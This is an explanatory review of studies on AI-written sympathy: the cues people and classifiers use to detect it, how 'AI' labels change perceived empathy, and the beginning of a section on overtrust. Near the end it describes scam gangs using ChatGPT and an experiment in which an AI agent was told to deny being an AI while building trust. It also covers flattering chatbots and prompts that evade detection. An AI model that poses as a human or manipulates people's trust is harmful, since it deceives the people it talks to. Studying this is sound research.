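The other three are self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience), assistance (offering to help in person) and questioning.

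Once someone has tagged each phrase, a reply becomes a string of letters, in which several pieces of advice in a row count as a single A. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would fit as many of the models' strings as possible. The longest version was:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means the item is optional. So the reply may open with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases and validates, perhaps adds some encouragement, and then alternates between practical help and reassurance. A reply also counts as a match if a shorter version of the pattern fits all of it.

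Suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time, despite practising every weekend. Here is an invented reply in the style of a model:

| Sentence | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear that. | X | `X?` |
| You practised every weekend and still didn't get the result you wanted. | P | `[PV]+` |
| It's natural to feel discouraged. | V | `[PV]+` |
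| You're clearly very determined. | E | `[XE]?` |
| Try asking your instructor for a mock test. | A | `[AIP]+` |
| Many good drivers need several attempts. | I | `[AIP]+` |
| Each test shows you what to work on. | R | `[VXER]+` |
| Book the next one for a time when you'll be rested. | A | `[AIP]+` |

The string XPVEAIRA fits a shorter version of the pattern exactly. A friend might instead write, "I failed four times. The last examiner actually sighed at me. I'm free on Sunday if you want to practise." This reply is self-disclosure followed by assistance, and it doesn't match because the pattern includes neither.

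In Study 1, three models and 27 freelancers with psychology degrees or similar qualifications replied to 101 Reddit posts, and human raters tagged the replies. The template matched between 83% and 90% of each model's replies. Because the researchers had built the template from these same replies, they tested it again in Study 2, on replies by newer versions of the three models to 1,000 posts. An LLM tagged those replies, and the template matched between 60% and 83%. Where it matched, it covered more than 80% of the reply in both studies.

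The template also matched 40% of the freelancers' replies, but only 6% of the Reddit comments in Study 2. The freelancers' training may have taught them to paraphrase and validate. Some may also have used AI, since the researchers removed only the obvious cases. If someone used the template to pick out AI replies from a set that was half AI-written, about 92% of the matches would be correct when Reddit commenters wrote the rest, but only 68% when the freelancers did.

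The models' replies in Study 1 also contained no self-disclosure, compared with 17% of the freelancers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments in Study 2. The models asked questions in at most 11% of their replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that developers may have chosen to avoid self-disclosure because a model that described its own divorce would be deceiving people. A user can easily override that choice. For example, Rahimov and colleagues told their model to include personal anecdotes in its Turing test chats. The absence of a personal story is also only weak evidence that a reply came from a model, since most of the freelancers didn't offer one either.

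None of this shows that readers notice the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect it to become noticeable after several exchanges. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) gives some evidence for this, reporting that in longer support conversations, models repeated the same kinds of move from one reply to the next at nearly double the human rate. Standard measures of overlapping words didn't detect this, so someone watching for repeated phrases would probably miss it too. That comparison used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

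### What software finds

People and models also use emotional language differently in much shorter texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely downloadable models imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit in one-sentence replies to posts. When the models were given a description of the user, a trained classifier could tell their replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy.

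The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to spot. They gave the models examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts, trained some models on users' replies, and picked the least machine-like of 20 candidates. Detection accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%. The writing examples helped consistently, but describing the user's personality made little difference.

At first, human and machine replies differed in many kinds of emotional and social language, including affection and optimism. Better prompts removed most of these differences, but some remained in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and in negative emotion on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues conclude that emotional cues last longest, but their results are more mixed, because average word length became the classifier's most useful clue on all three platforms. Most of the models were small, though a larger one did no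 better.

*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) describes software trained to recognise emotions in text. Software trained on human writing did much worse on AI writing, and software trained on AI writing did much worse on human writing. This suggests that models and people use somewhat different language for the same emotions. But software can combine hundreds of tiny differences that no reader would consciously notice, so these results don't show that people can tell the two kinds of writing apart.

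### Signs that mislead readers

Readers' ideas about machine writing can be so unreliable that guessing would work as well. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read self-descriptions for job, dating and Airbnb profiles, some written by real users and some by models of the GPT-3 generation, before ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly between 50% and 52% of the time.

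Readers agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they weren't answering at random. They shared the same mistaken ideas. Many said that family stories or a warm, genuine tone suggested a human. They did judge profiles human more often when the profiles mentioned family or used words like "I", but these features were equally common in the models' profiles. Readers also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although profiles with mistakes were more likely to be human.

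Nonsense and repetition were useful signs because both were more common in the models' profiles, but readers gave them too little weight. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that readers who relied only on these two signs could have reached 58.8% accuracy, and even that figure came from pooling two or three people's opinions of each profile. Nonsense is probably a much rarer giveaway now.

The researchers then used the readers' reliance on misleading cues to find machine-written profiles that seemed more human than real ones. They trained software to predict which profiles people would call human, and used it to select from a model's output. New readers called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. GPT-4.5 later had a similar advantage over real people in live chats.

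Emotional tone misled professional translators as well. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell gave 69 of them three short stories in Italian. ChatGPT-4o wrote two, and the novelist Alberto Moravia wrote the third, published in 1954. On a scale from 0 (human) to 10 (machine), Moravia's story averaged 4.8 and ChatGPT's averaged 4.2 and 5.6.

Thirty-two translators thought a human had written one of ChatGPT's stories, some citing its emotional richness and genuine-sounding expressions. Another 26 correctly attributed it to a machine, some citing its emotional flatness. Some who thought a machine had written Moravia's story complained about its grammar, but Farrell thinks Moravia probably broke the rules on purpose to show the characters' social background.

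Of the 68 translators who scored all three stories, 11 clearly separated machine from human writing correctly, and nine clearly separated them but got them backwards. Farrell calculates that 11 correct answers would be unlikely from guessing, and credits these translators with analytical skill. A simpler explanation is that all 20 noticed a difference but didn't know which side was the machine's, in which case about ten would be right by chance.

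In one of ChatGPT's stories, a character knocks on a door and a doorbell rings. This was a much better clue, but only two translators mentioned it. Farrell also recommends looking for sentences that vary little in length and structure. That advice has weaker support, because it comes largely from the explanations of people who happened to be right, and others praised the same stories for their flow.

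Outside experiments, people sometimes use "AI-generated" to mean "bad". Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that in 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected AI had written the book. Some reviewers cited specific evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used the phrase to complain about shallow or formulaic writing. People judging GPT-2's jokes had also associated poor quality with AI.

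### People who do better

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as *National Geographic* and *The New York Times*, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

Four freelancers who didn't use LLMs for writing labeled 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch "AI", but also about 52% of the human-written ones. They could barely tell the difference, though they were confident in their answers. Five others, who often used LLMs for writing or editing, labeled 93% of the machine-written articles "AI" and only about 3% of the human-written ones. Their d′ was more than 3, higher than any other human result described so far.

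The researchers came across the first of these experts in a small trial, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, people who write and edit for a living may differ from other readers in ways unrelated to AI.

The five experts then judged four more batches. These included articles by a different company's model, articles the researchers paraphrased with software, and articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. For the last batch, the researchers asked the experts which signs they looked for and told o1-pro to avoid those signs. The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

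The vote hides a sharp drop in one expert's accuracy. This expert recognised at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's and none in the last batch. The contractions and slang in o1-pro's articles misled this expert, who took them as signs of a human writer. A cue that works well for one model can fail with the next. The other four experts relied on different cues, such as whether quotations sounded natural, and did almost as well as before.

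Vocabulary was the experts' most common clue, appearing in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure at 36%. They mentioned words such as "testament" and "crucial", groups of three examples, and a lack of surprise or humour. One noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of these clues would be missing from a four-sentence condolence message, so the experts might do much worse with simulated emotion, though nobody seems to have tested them on it.

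Larger studies also find that expertise helps, but by less. Loth and colleagues had people judge news articles, and self-reported expertise correlated with accuracy at 0.35, which explains about 12% of the differences in their accuracy. Accuracy also declined after about 30 articles, apparently because people got tired.

### Learning from feedback

Readers can learn to spot some of these cues within an hour if someone tells them when they are wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, but its original author wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had correctly identified which was which.

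Participants who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time (d′ of about 0.55), compared with 55.4% (d′ of about 0.19) for those who didn't. Only the group with feedback improved as the experiment went on.

Participants tended to assume, mistakenly, that the more readable passage was the human one, and feedback weakened this belief. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the assumption happened to be true as when it was false, compared with about three times as high with feedback. Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Those who got none were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain.

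The improvement was modest and came from one practice session with one model. The researchers also set GPT-4o to choose the most likely next word every time, which encourages repetition. In one passage, a mushroom expert repeats "I love" for several sentences, about mushrooms, then their smell, shape, colours and so on. The researchers didn't test whether people could still use what they had learned a month later, or with a less repetitive model.

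Feedback made no difference to people's accuracy on the professional profiles that Jakesch and colleagues tested (51.2% with feedback). Paying people for correct answers about dating profiles didn't help much either (51.6%). Jakesch and colleagues had customised their models to write profiles, which may have left fewer obvious patterns for people to learn than there were in GPT-4o's Czech texts.

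Giving people a list of signs can mislead them. In an earlier experiment by Farrell, 23 translation students learned to look for typical faults in AI writing. Only two then did well, and the students found most of the faults in the human writing too.

How often people used AI had no clear effect on their accuracy in the Czech experiment, which seems to contradict the results of Russell and colleagues. The likely explanation is that only some uses of AI teach people to recognise its writing. People who edit a chatbot's drafts know which sentences it wrote and repeatedly see the same patterns, but people who use AI as a search engine or scroll past unlabelled posts don't get that practice. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which more exposure to a mixture of human and AI content did not improve detection, and may have made AI text seem more human. If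 that is right, people won't become good at detecting AI writing just because there is more of it online.

### Why detection changes over time

A new model can drop an old model's habits. The extra length that helped people spot GPT-4's answers in tests by Zhao and colleagues had largely disappeared with GPT-5. The empathy template may be fading too. It matched 90% of the replies by one version of the Chinese model Qwen and only 60% of those by the next, but for Meta's Llama the share only fell from 85% to 83%. The posts and the tagging method also changed between the two studies, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop. Developers have little reason to remove the template, since readers rated the models' replies about 4.2 out of 5 for empathy and the freelancers' replies 3.7.

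A user can quickly make a model harder to detect by telling it to sound human. Vocabulary cues go first. In the last batch of articles in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, o1-pro had instructions to hide its habits, and the share of the experts' correct explanations that mentioned vocabulary fell from 57% to 42%. A prompt can easily list words to avoid, but a lack of originality is harder to fix that way.

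People may also use a model differently if they expect someone to check. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges who compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's picked the warned writer's as human 54% of the time. Most writers in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged, and Tabach found no measurable difference in style between the groups. The effect may not be real, because the statistical test treated 1,999 verdicts as independent when they concerned only 41 texts. A few unusually human-sounding texts could have produced it.

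As people see more AI content, they may get better at recognising it, or they may just become more suspicious. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) tracked r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people post media and ask whether AI made it. Suspicion rose by about 1.6 percentage points a month for AI posts and 1.3 for real ones, with no reliable difference between the two rates. Each month, the odds that the forum would recognise an AI post rose by about 14%, but the odds that it would wrongly call a real post AI rose by about 16%.

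That looks like a change in response bias rather than discriminability, although the results for AI posts alone would suggest that the forum was improving. But the posts also changed from month to month. If AI images became more realistic over the same period, forum members must have become more skilled to keep separating real from fake equally well. We can't tell from the record whether this happened or whether both the images' realism and the members' skill stayed the same.

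Detection can also get harder because human writing changes. Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that people who get used to the empathy template will start to use it themselves and expect it from their friends. They have no evidence that this is happening yet, but it would quickly make the template less useful as a cue. If Reddit commenters used the template as often as the freelancers did, while models stayed the same and still wrote half the replies, 64% of the replies that matched the template would come from models, instead of 92%.

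### Why studies from different years don't show a trend

Ramos's review, the broadest recent summary of how well people detect AI content, found that overall they do little better than chance. Of its 30 studies, 17 concluded that people could not reliably tell, six that they could, and seven took no clear position. Ramos adds that the results suggest people have not meaningfully improved over time.

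The review cannot support that last claim, because it covered only papers from 2025 and 2026. Ramos also searched only one database, Scopus, which can miss recent computer science papers and preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). The search returned 22,541 records in order of relevance. Ramos screened the first 1,200 and stopped after 100 in a row were unsuitable. Stopping there was a sensible way to save time, but Ramos may have missed relevant studies further down the list.

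Counting studies' conclusions is also a rough way to measure people's ability. The voice clone study by Barrington and colleagues is counted among the 17 negative ones because the researchers described people as "poorly equipped" to detect clones, although its listeners did clearly better than chance. Listeners in the British clone study could hardly tell the clones from real voices, yet it is among the six positive ones. The tasks also had little in common, and included judging spine scan reports, half-marathon training plans and phone wallpapers. Only a handful of the 30 studies involved anything like sympathy or emotion, so the total is a weak guide to how well people detect either.

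Comparing single studies from different years is no more reliable. Readers were much better at spotting GPT-4's advice in research published in 2024 than in the 2023 study of newspaper columns, but the human advice also came from ordinary people instead of professional columnists. The Turing tests seem to show the opposite trend, with machines passing more often each year, but the prompts and format changed along with the models.

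A new paper often describes an old model. Farrell's paper came out in 2026, but the translators read the stories in December 2024, and ChatGPT had written them for a previous study. In the Czech experiment, people judged texts in early 2025 that GPT-4o had written in June 2024. By the time such results appear, readers may have learned to recognize the old model's habits, and newer models may no longer show them, so people may be better or worse at detecting AI than the paper reports.

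### What a repeated test would show

To measure a trend, researchers would have to keep everything the same except one thing. They could start by storing a large set of human and machine texts, then show the same set to new judges every year. Any change in d′ would have to come from the judges, because the texts would be identical. Each year they would also collect new texts, using the same tasks and instructions. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

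| Judges from | Texts from | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2026 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 2026 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 2028 | 0.9 |

The middle row shows that people had become better at detecting AI, by 0.4, but that the newer texts were harder, by 0.7. The top and bottom rows alone would suggest that people had become slightly worse.

The researchers could then find out why the newer texts were harder to tell apart by changing one thing at a time. To measure the effect of the model, they could pair the old human texts with a new model's replies to the old prompt. To measure the effect of prompting, they could then give the new model the best prompt found by 2028. Finally, they could replace the old human texts with new ones to test whether people had begun to write more like machines. They would need to supervise the new writers, since some might otherwise submit text from a chatbot.

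The stored texts would have to stay private so that judges couldn't have seen them before. The researchers would need to recruit judges from the same kinds of people each year. They would also have to report bias as well as d′, because otherwise a public that had only become more suspicious could appear more skilful. Finally, they would need plenty of texts, since a few unusual ones can distort the result however many judges read them.

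Existing studies cover parts of this design. Kleinberg and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the task the same, and Zhao and colleagues compared two models on one task. None of the studies described here covers the middle row of the table by giving an old set of emotional texts to new readers a year or two later, so there is no direct measure of how much audiences have learned.

Dibia collected all the reviews for the Amazon study between 28 February and 7 March 2026, and planned to release the data and scoring method so that the study could be repeated later. In 35% of the sample's critical reviews of books about generative AI, the reviewer suspected AI authorship, compared with less than 6% in every other category. Repeating the study could show whether suspicion has spread to books on gardening and history, but not whether it is correct, because nobody knows for certain which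 of the books AI wrote.

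## How does believing that a machine is speaking change trust?

People usually rate a machine's sympathetic reply as more empathic than a person's when they don't know who wrote it. They usually rate the same reply lower when they believe a machine wrote it, though often still above the person's. But when people can choose, they still ask a person for sympathy more often than they ask a machine, even when they later rate the machine's replies higher.

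Most of this research measures perceived empathy, closeness or comfort, which can lead to trust but aren't the same thing. In the Mandarin voice experiment, listeners did report on trust, and they trusted a voice less when they believed it was artificial. Kleinert et al. tried to measure trust by letting participants transfer real money to their conversation partner. Nearly half transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the analysis.

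### Two effects in opposite directions

In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for both effects. They pooled 19 comparisons between AI and human replies, and the AI replies scored higher in every one. The average difference (Hedges' g) was 0.54, or about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026) found that AI scored higher in 13 of 15 medical studies.

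Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives and sent each of them a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or from another person. The AI replies made people feel more heard. Independent raters found that the AI replies offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. Having fewer suggestions explains part of the advantage, because people in distress often don't want them.

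The psychologist Mark Thornton offers another explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. When hundreds of people guess a cow's weight, their errors cancel out and the average is closer than most of the guesses. Thornton thinks that a model trained on millions of people's attempts to comfort others similarly averages out their mistakes.

Yin and colleagues also varied what they told people about the source, independently of who had written the reply. People felt less heard when they believed that the reply came from AI. When the labels were true, this effect roughly cancelled out the advantage of the AI-written replies, and people felt equally heard by the AI and by the person.

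*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest set of experiments on labeling replies as human or AI, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* describes the first study's procedure. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing back. A model wrote every reply, with instructions to show understanding, shared feeling and care.

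Replies that supposedly came from a person seemed more empathic and supportive. They also left people with more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. These results held for short and long replies, different delays and several models.

### How much of the lead survives

In the experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Rubin and colleagues, people judged replies to their own troubles. People who judge replies to somebody else seem to mind the label less. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, repeated their first experiment with labels for half of the raters. On a five-point scale, raters scored GPT-4 higher for compassion than selected members of the public by 0.65 points without labels and by 0.27 points with them.

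In the second experiment, trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replaced the members of the public. GPT-4 led by 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 with them. In both experiments, labels cut GPT-4's lead by more than half, but raters still preferred its replies when they knew a machine had written them. We can't tell from these figures whether the machine lost credit or the humans gained it, because the raters who saw labels saw them on both replies.

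Labels had even less effect in the two relationship-advice experiments by Festor and colleagues, which used the 100 human-sounding texts described earlier. In the first, with ratings from 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58, but the labels made no significant difference to any of the four ratings.

The labels in that experiment were easy to miss. Afterwards, 31% of participants couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author, and the researchers excluded them. For the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. They analysed ratings from 500 people and found that the label did matter. Advice labelled human averaged 3.91 for overall quality and 3.41 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.60 and 3.08 for advice labelled AI. The true source still affected quality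 more than the label did (4.05 for GPT-4, 3.46 for people), but it made no difference to emotional empathy.

Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI is limited. That conclusion depends partly on their threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.01. The label's effects on motivational and cognitive empathy had p-values of 0.012 and 0.04, which would both pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also checked whether people remembered the label but not whether they believed it.

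In one small study, telling people which therapy excerpts came from ChatGPT reversed their preference. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Pareek and Jain in which 84 trainee clinical psychologists in India rated excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three that ChatGPT had written. When the sources were hidden, the ChatGPT excerpts scored higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the trainees preferred the ChatGPT excerpts, which they now thought were human. Once they learned the truth, they preferred the real therapists.

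People training to be therapists have an obvious reason to value human therapists. Because the true labels came last, they may also have reacted to learning that the researchers had misled them. The study used only three excerpts from each source, so it is better evidence that a label can reverse a ranking than that it usually does.

### Choosing a person anyway

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI replied to them, whereas the experiments above all assigned the reply. Participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", and the reply really came from that source.

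| | Human replies written by | Human deck chosen | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (152 people) | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.9 |
| Study 2 (196 people) | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.8 |
| Study 3 (195 people) | Selected members of the public and crisis responders | 62% | 0.2 |

Participants in the first study mildly preferred humans, choosing them between 11 and 12 times out of 20 on average. Some may have switched between the decks out of curiosity, which would pull the average towards 10 and hide a stronger preference. A quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

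Participants rated only the replies they had picked, so if they chose the AI mostly in situations where they expected it to do well, its average rating would be too high. Still, GPT-4o's lead in the first two studies is large, and it fits the results of experiments that assigned the replies.

In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people who could get a reply from an AI immediately were willing to wait significantly longer for one from a person.

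### Closeness to a partner who discloses more

Kleinert et al. tested whether the label affects how close people feel to a new acquaintance. German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to set questions with a partner of the same gender. Some pairs made small talk, and others answered more personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

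Real students had written some of the partners' answers beforehand, and Google's PaLM 2 had written the others in the role of six invented students. Random pauses made the exchanges seem live, as if someone was typing.

When participants thought they were talking to a person, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 out of 9) than to the real students (3.85) after personal questions. After small talk they felt closer to the real students, but that difference could be chance. The AI's invented students revealed more about themselves than the real students did, though their memories were made up, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more.

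Other participants answered the same personal questions after being told, truly or falsely, that their partner was an AI. They felt less close to their partner (3.72 on average) than those who believed their partner was human (4.17), though they still felt closer at the end than at the start. They also wrote about 8% less. People who wrote less felt less close. They may have held back from the start, or they may have lost interest in a partner they didn't feel close to.

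The study's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". Judging by the averages, partners labelled AI scored about 3.7 whether a person or PaLM 2 had written their answers, which fits the title. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the "only" is less certain than the title suggests. PaLM 2 was also an old model when the study came out, and six invented students are a small sample of what it could write.

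### When the machine label helps

A person who comforts you may also think badly of you. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about it to a coworker or an AI system, and then all heard the same supportive message.

People who believed that the message came from AI worried less about being judged (3.00 on a five-point scale, against 3.45 for the coworker). They also felt less anxious (3.19 against 3.73) and less stressed. A second experiment with 1,099 people got similar results. In that experiment, a stranger from a support hotline was no better than the coworker, so AI's advantage didn't depend on having to face the same person at work the next day.

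The benefit is less clear in real exchanges. In the third experiment, 448 people described an unpleasant encounter they'd had and got one message back, from either GPT-3.5 or another participant. Those who got the AI's message again worried less about being judged, but they were no less anxious, stressed or upset. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this because the quality of the replies varied. They rely instead on a statistical analysis in which less worry about judgement went with less distress. That analysis can't rule out that people worried less because they felt better for other reasons.

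They also found that people thought better of AI because of their low expectations. Before the fourth experiment, participants rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.18 out of 7 and AI's at 2.77. Everyone then talked to GPT-4o, but half believed they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", those who knew it was AI gave it 72 and those who believed it was a person gave it 65.

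This is consistent with the finding that an AI label lowers perceived empathy. A reply can exceed expectations and still seem less empathic than one that only meets them, as when one person expects a 3 for empathy and gets a 5, while another expects a 6 and gets a 6. Some participants may also have realised that the "trained person" was a chatbot, and their annoyance would have widened the gap.

In a fifth experiment, though, people who knew they were talking to AI also rated the support as more effective (3.00 against 2.59). The upsets were all minor, such as a rude stranger or a disagreement at work. A bereaved person may care less about being judged and more about not being alone.

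### Why the label matters

One explanation is that people doubt that a machine feels anything. This fits what Rubin and colleagues found, that replies stressing shared feeling and care accounted for most of the label's effect. Emotional empathy was also the only facet the label clearly affected in the second experiment by Festor and colleagues.

Personal stories are a stronger test because a story about the writer's own life is false if nobody lived it. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* measured how much empathy readers felt for the people in such stories. When readers didn't know who had written the stories, human stories averaged 4.01 and stories from a collection written by ChatGPT averaged 3.83. The gap grew from 0.18 points to 0.49 when they knew.

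Another group read stories that ChatGPT had written to match an experience of their own. These moved readers more than human stories did when the author was hidden (4.30 against 3.96), and about equally when the author was shown. The close match to the reader's experience apparently made up for the lack of a real person in the story.

Doubt about feeling can't be the whole explanation, because labels also lower ratings that have nothing to do with emotion. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the US and UK rated news headlines. They rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The trainee psychologists also thought the real therapists' words were more factually correct once they knew that therapists had written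 them.

A general dislike of AI would explain those results, but it fits less well with the experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk, in which people felt better after a message they attributed to AI. Festor and colleagues found that people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings. If dislike were the cause, the label should also have affected those people less, but Festor and colleagues don't report whether it did. So some people probably mark AI down for being AI, but how much this contributes to the label's effect is unclear.

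The third explanation is that sympathy takes a machine no effort, and effort helps to show that a sender cares. A result from Wenger and colleagues fits this explanation poorly. When asked how much effort had gone into each reply, participants rated the AI's effort higher than the humans', by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.8 in the second.

They were probably judging how much work seemed to have gone into the text, since a chatbot doesn't give up its time to write to someone. The second study supports this reading. Each extra point of perceived effort went with an extra 1.00 point of perceived empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 for AI replies. Effort seems to count for more when it comes from someone who could have spent it on something else. But this is a correlation, and a reply that seems kind may also make its writer seem hard-working.

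People may also value human empathy as a sign of who will support them later, as *Empathy as a predictive signal* argues. This would explain why people choose a human whose reply they expect to be worse. The explanation fits friends and relatives well, but the humans in these experiments were strangers whom the participants would never meet. If the theory is right, people must be applying a habit from ordinary life to a situation where it has no use. An experiment could test this by offering a choice between an AI, a stranger and someone the participant will see again.

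### What suspicion costs honest writers

Human writers can also lose credit if readers suspect they used AI. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, participants gave lower ratings to replies presented as human when they suspected AI help, even though nobody had prompted that suspicion.

That finding has two limits as evidence about honest writers. A model had written all of those replies, so the suspicion was correct. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who finds a reply cold may decide that a machine wrote it, as people did with GPT-2's weak jokes.

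Experiments that falsely label human writing as AI-written avoid both problems. The table shows how much lower texts scored with an AI label than with a human one. The closeness figures are approximate and calculated from the averages that Kleinert et al. report.

| Rating | Loss for human-written text | Loss for machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (Festor and colleagues, first experiment, out of 5) | 0.12 | 0.22 |
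| Cognitive empathy (same) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Emotional empathy (same) | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Motivational empathy (same) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Closeness (Kleinert et al., out of 9) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The losses for human writers are small, and in most rows they are smaller than the machine's. That difference may be due to chance, because neither study found a reliable difference between the two columns. The first four rows also come from the experiment in which many people missed the label. The trainee psychologists penalised human writing much more heavily, giving the real therapists' words much lower scores when they thought a machine had written them.

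How much honest writers lose overall depends on how often readers suspect them and how much those readers then mark them down. When Festor and colleagues made the label obvious, scores for emotional empathy fell by 0.33 points. In the contest between therapists and ChatGPT, readers who had to name the author attributed 44% of the therapists' replies to ChatGPT. If suspicion lowers scores as much as the label did, the therapists' replies would lose about 0.15 points on average, with the entire loss falling on the 44% that readers attributed to ChatGPT.

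That estimate applies only to readers who already wonder about the source. Readers of the emails from "Alex" didn't rate the sender lower for possible AI use until someone told them about it. Honest writers therefore risk losing the most trust where people have learned to be suspicious, such as on the Reddit forum whose members became more likely to call real posts fake.

People who use a model only to correct their spelling may lose as much trust as people who use one to write the whole message. Altay and Gilardi found that readers distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they assume a machine did all the work. If readers assume the same about personal messages, someone who spends an hour writing a condolence letter and then has a chatbot check the grammar could get no credit for that effort.

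## When does simulated emotion lead to too much trust?

People can trust a machine too much because they think it is a person, or because they know it is a machine but take its warmth as a sign that it is competent or on their side. In a small experiment modelled on romance scams, participants trusted a machine posing as a person more than they trusted an actual person. Larger experiments found that people trust flattering chatbots more, and that models trained to be warm make more mistakes. For political arguments, hiding a chatbot's purpose seems to matter more than hiding that it is a machine.

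### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability and incentives warrant. Overtrust means relying on it more than that, and undertrust means relying on it less. An accurate chatbot that earns commission on the products it recommends deserves less trust than its accuracy alone would suggest. Even without a commission, a chatbot that often gets doses wrong deserves little trust about medicine.

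Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Someone who acts on all 100 answers trusts it too much. Someone who acts on 80 answers picked at random relies on it about the right amount, but on average acts on 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Good calibration also means acting on a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A friendly tone may persuade people to act on more answers, but it helps them pick the right ones only if friendlier answers are more accurate.

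### Trusting a machine as a person

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks building an online friendship or romance before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to send the messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Nobody described a scam run entirely without people, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

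The researchers then tested whether a machine could build the necessary trust. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people through a week of WhatsApp messages. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to deny being an AI. Both kept the conversation platonic and followed similar plans for winning trust. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and on the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

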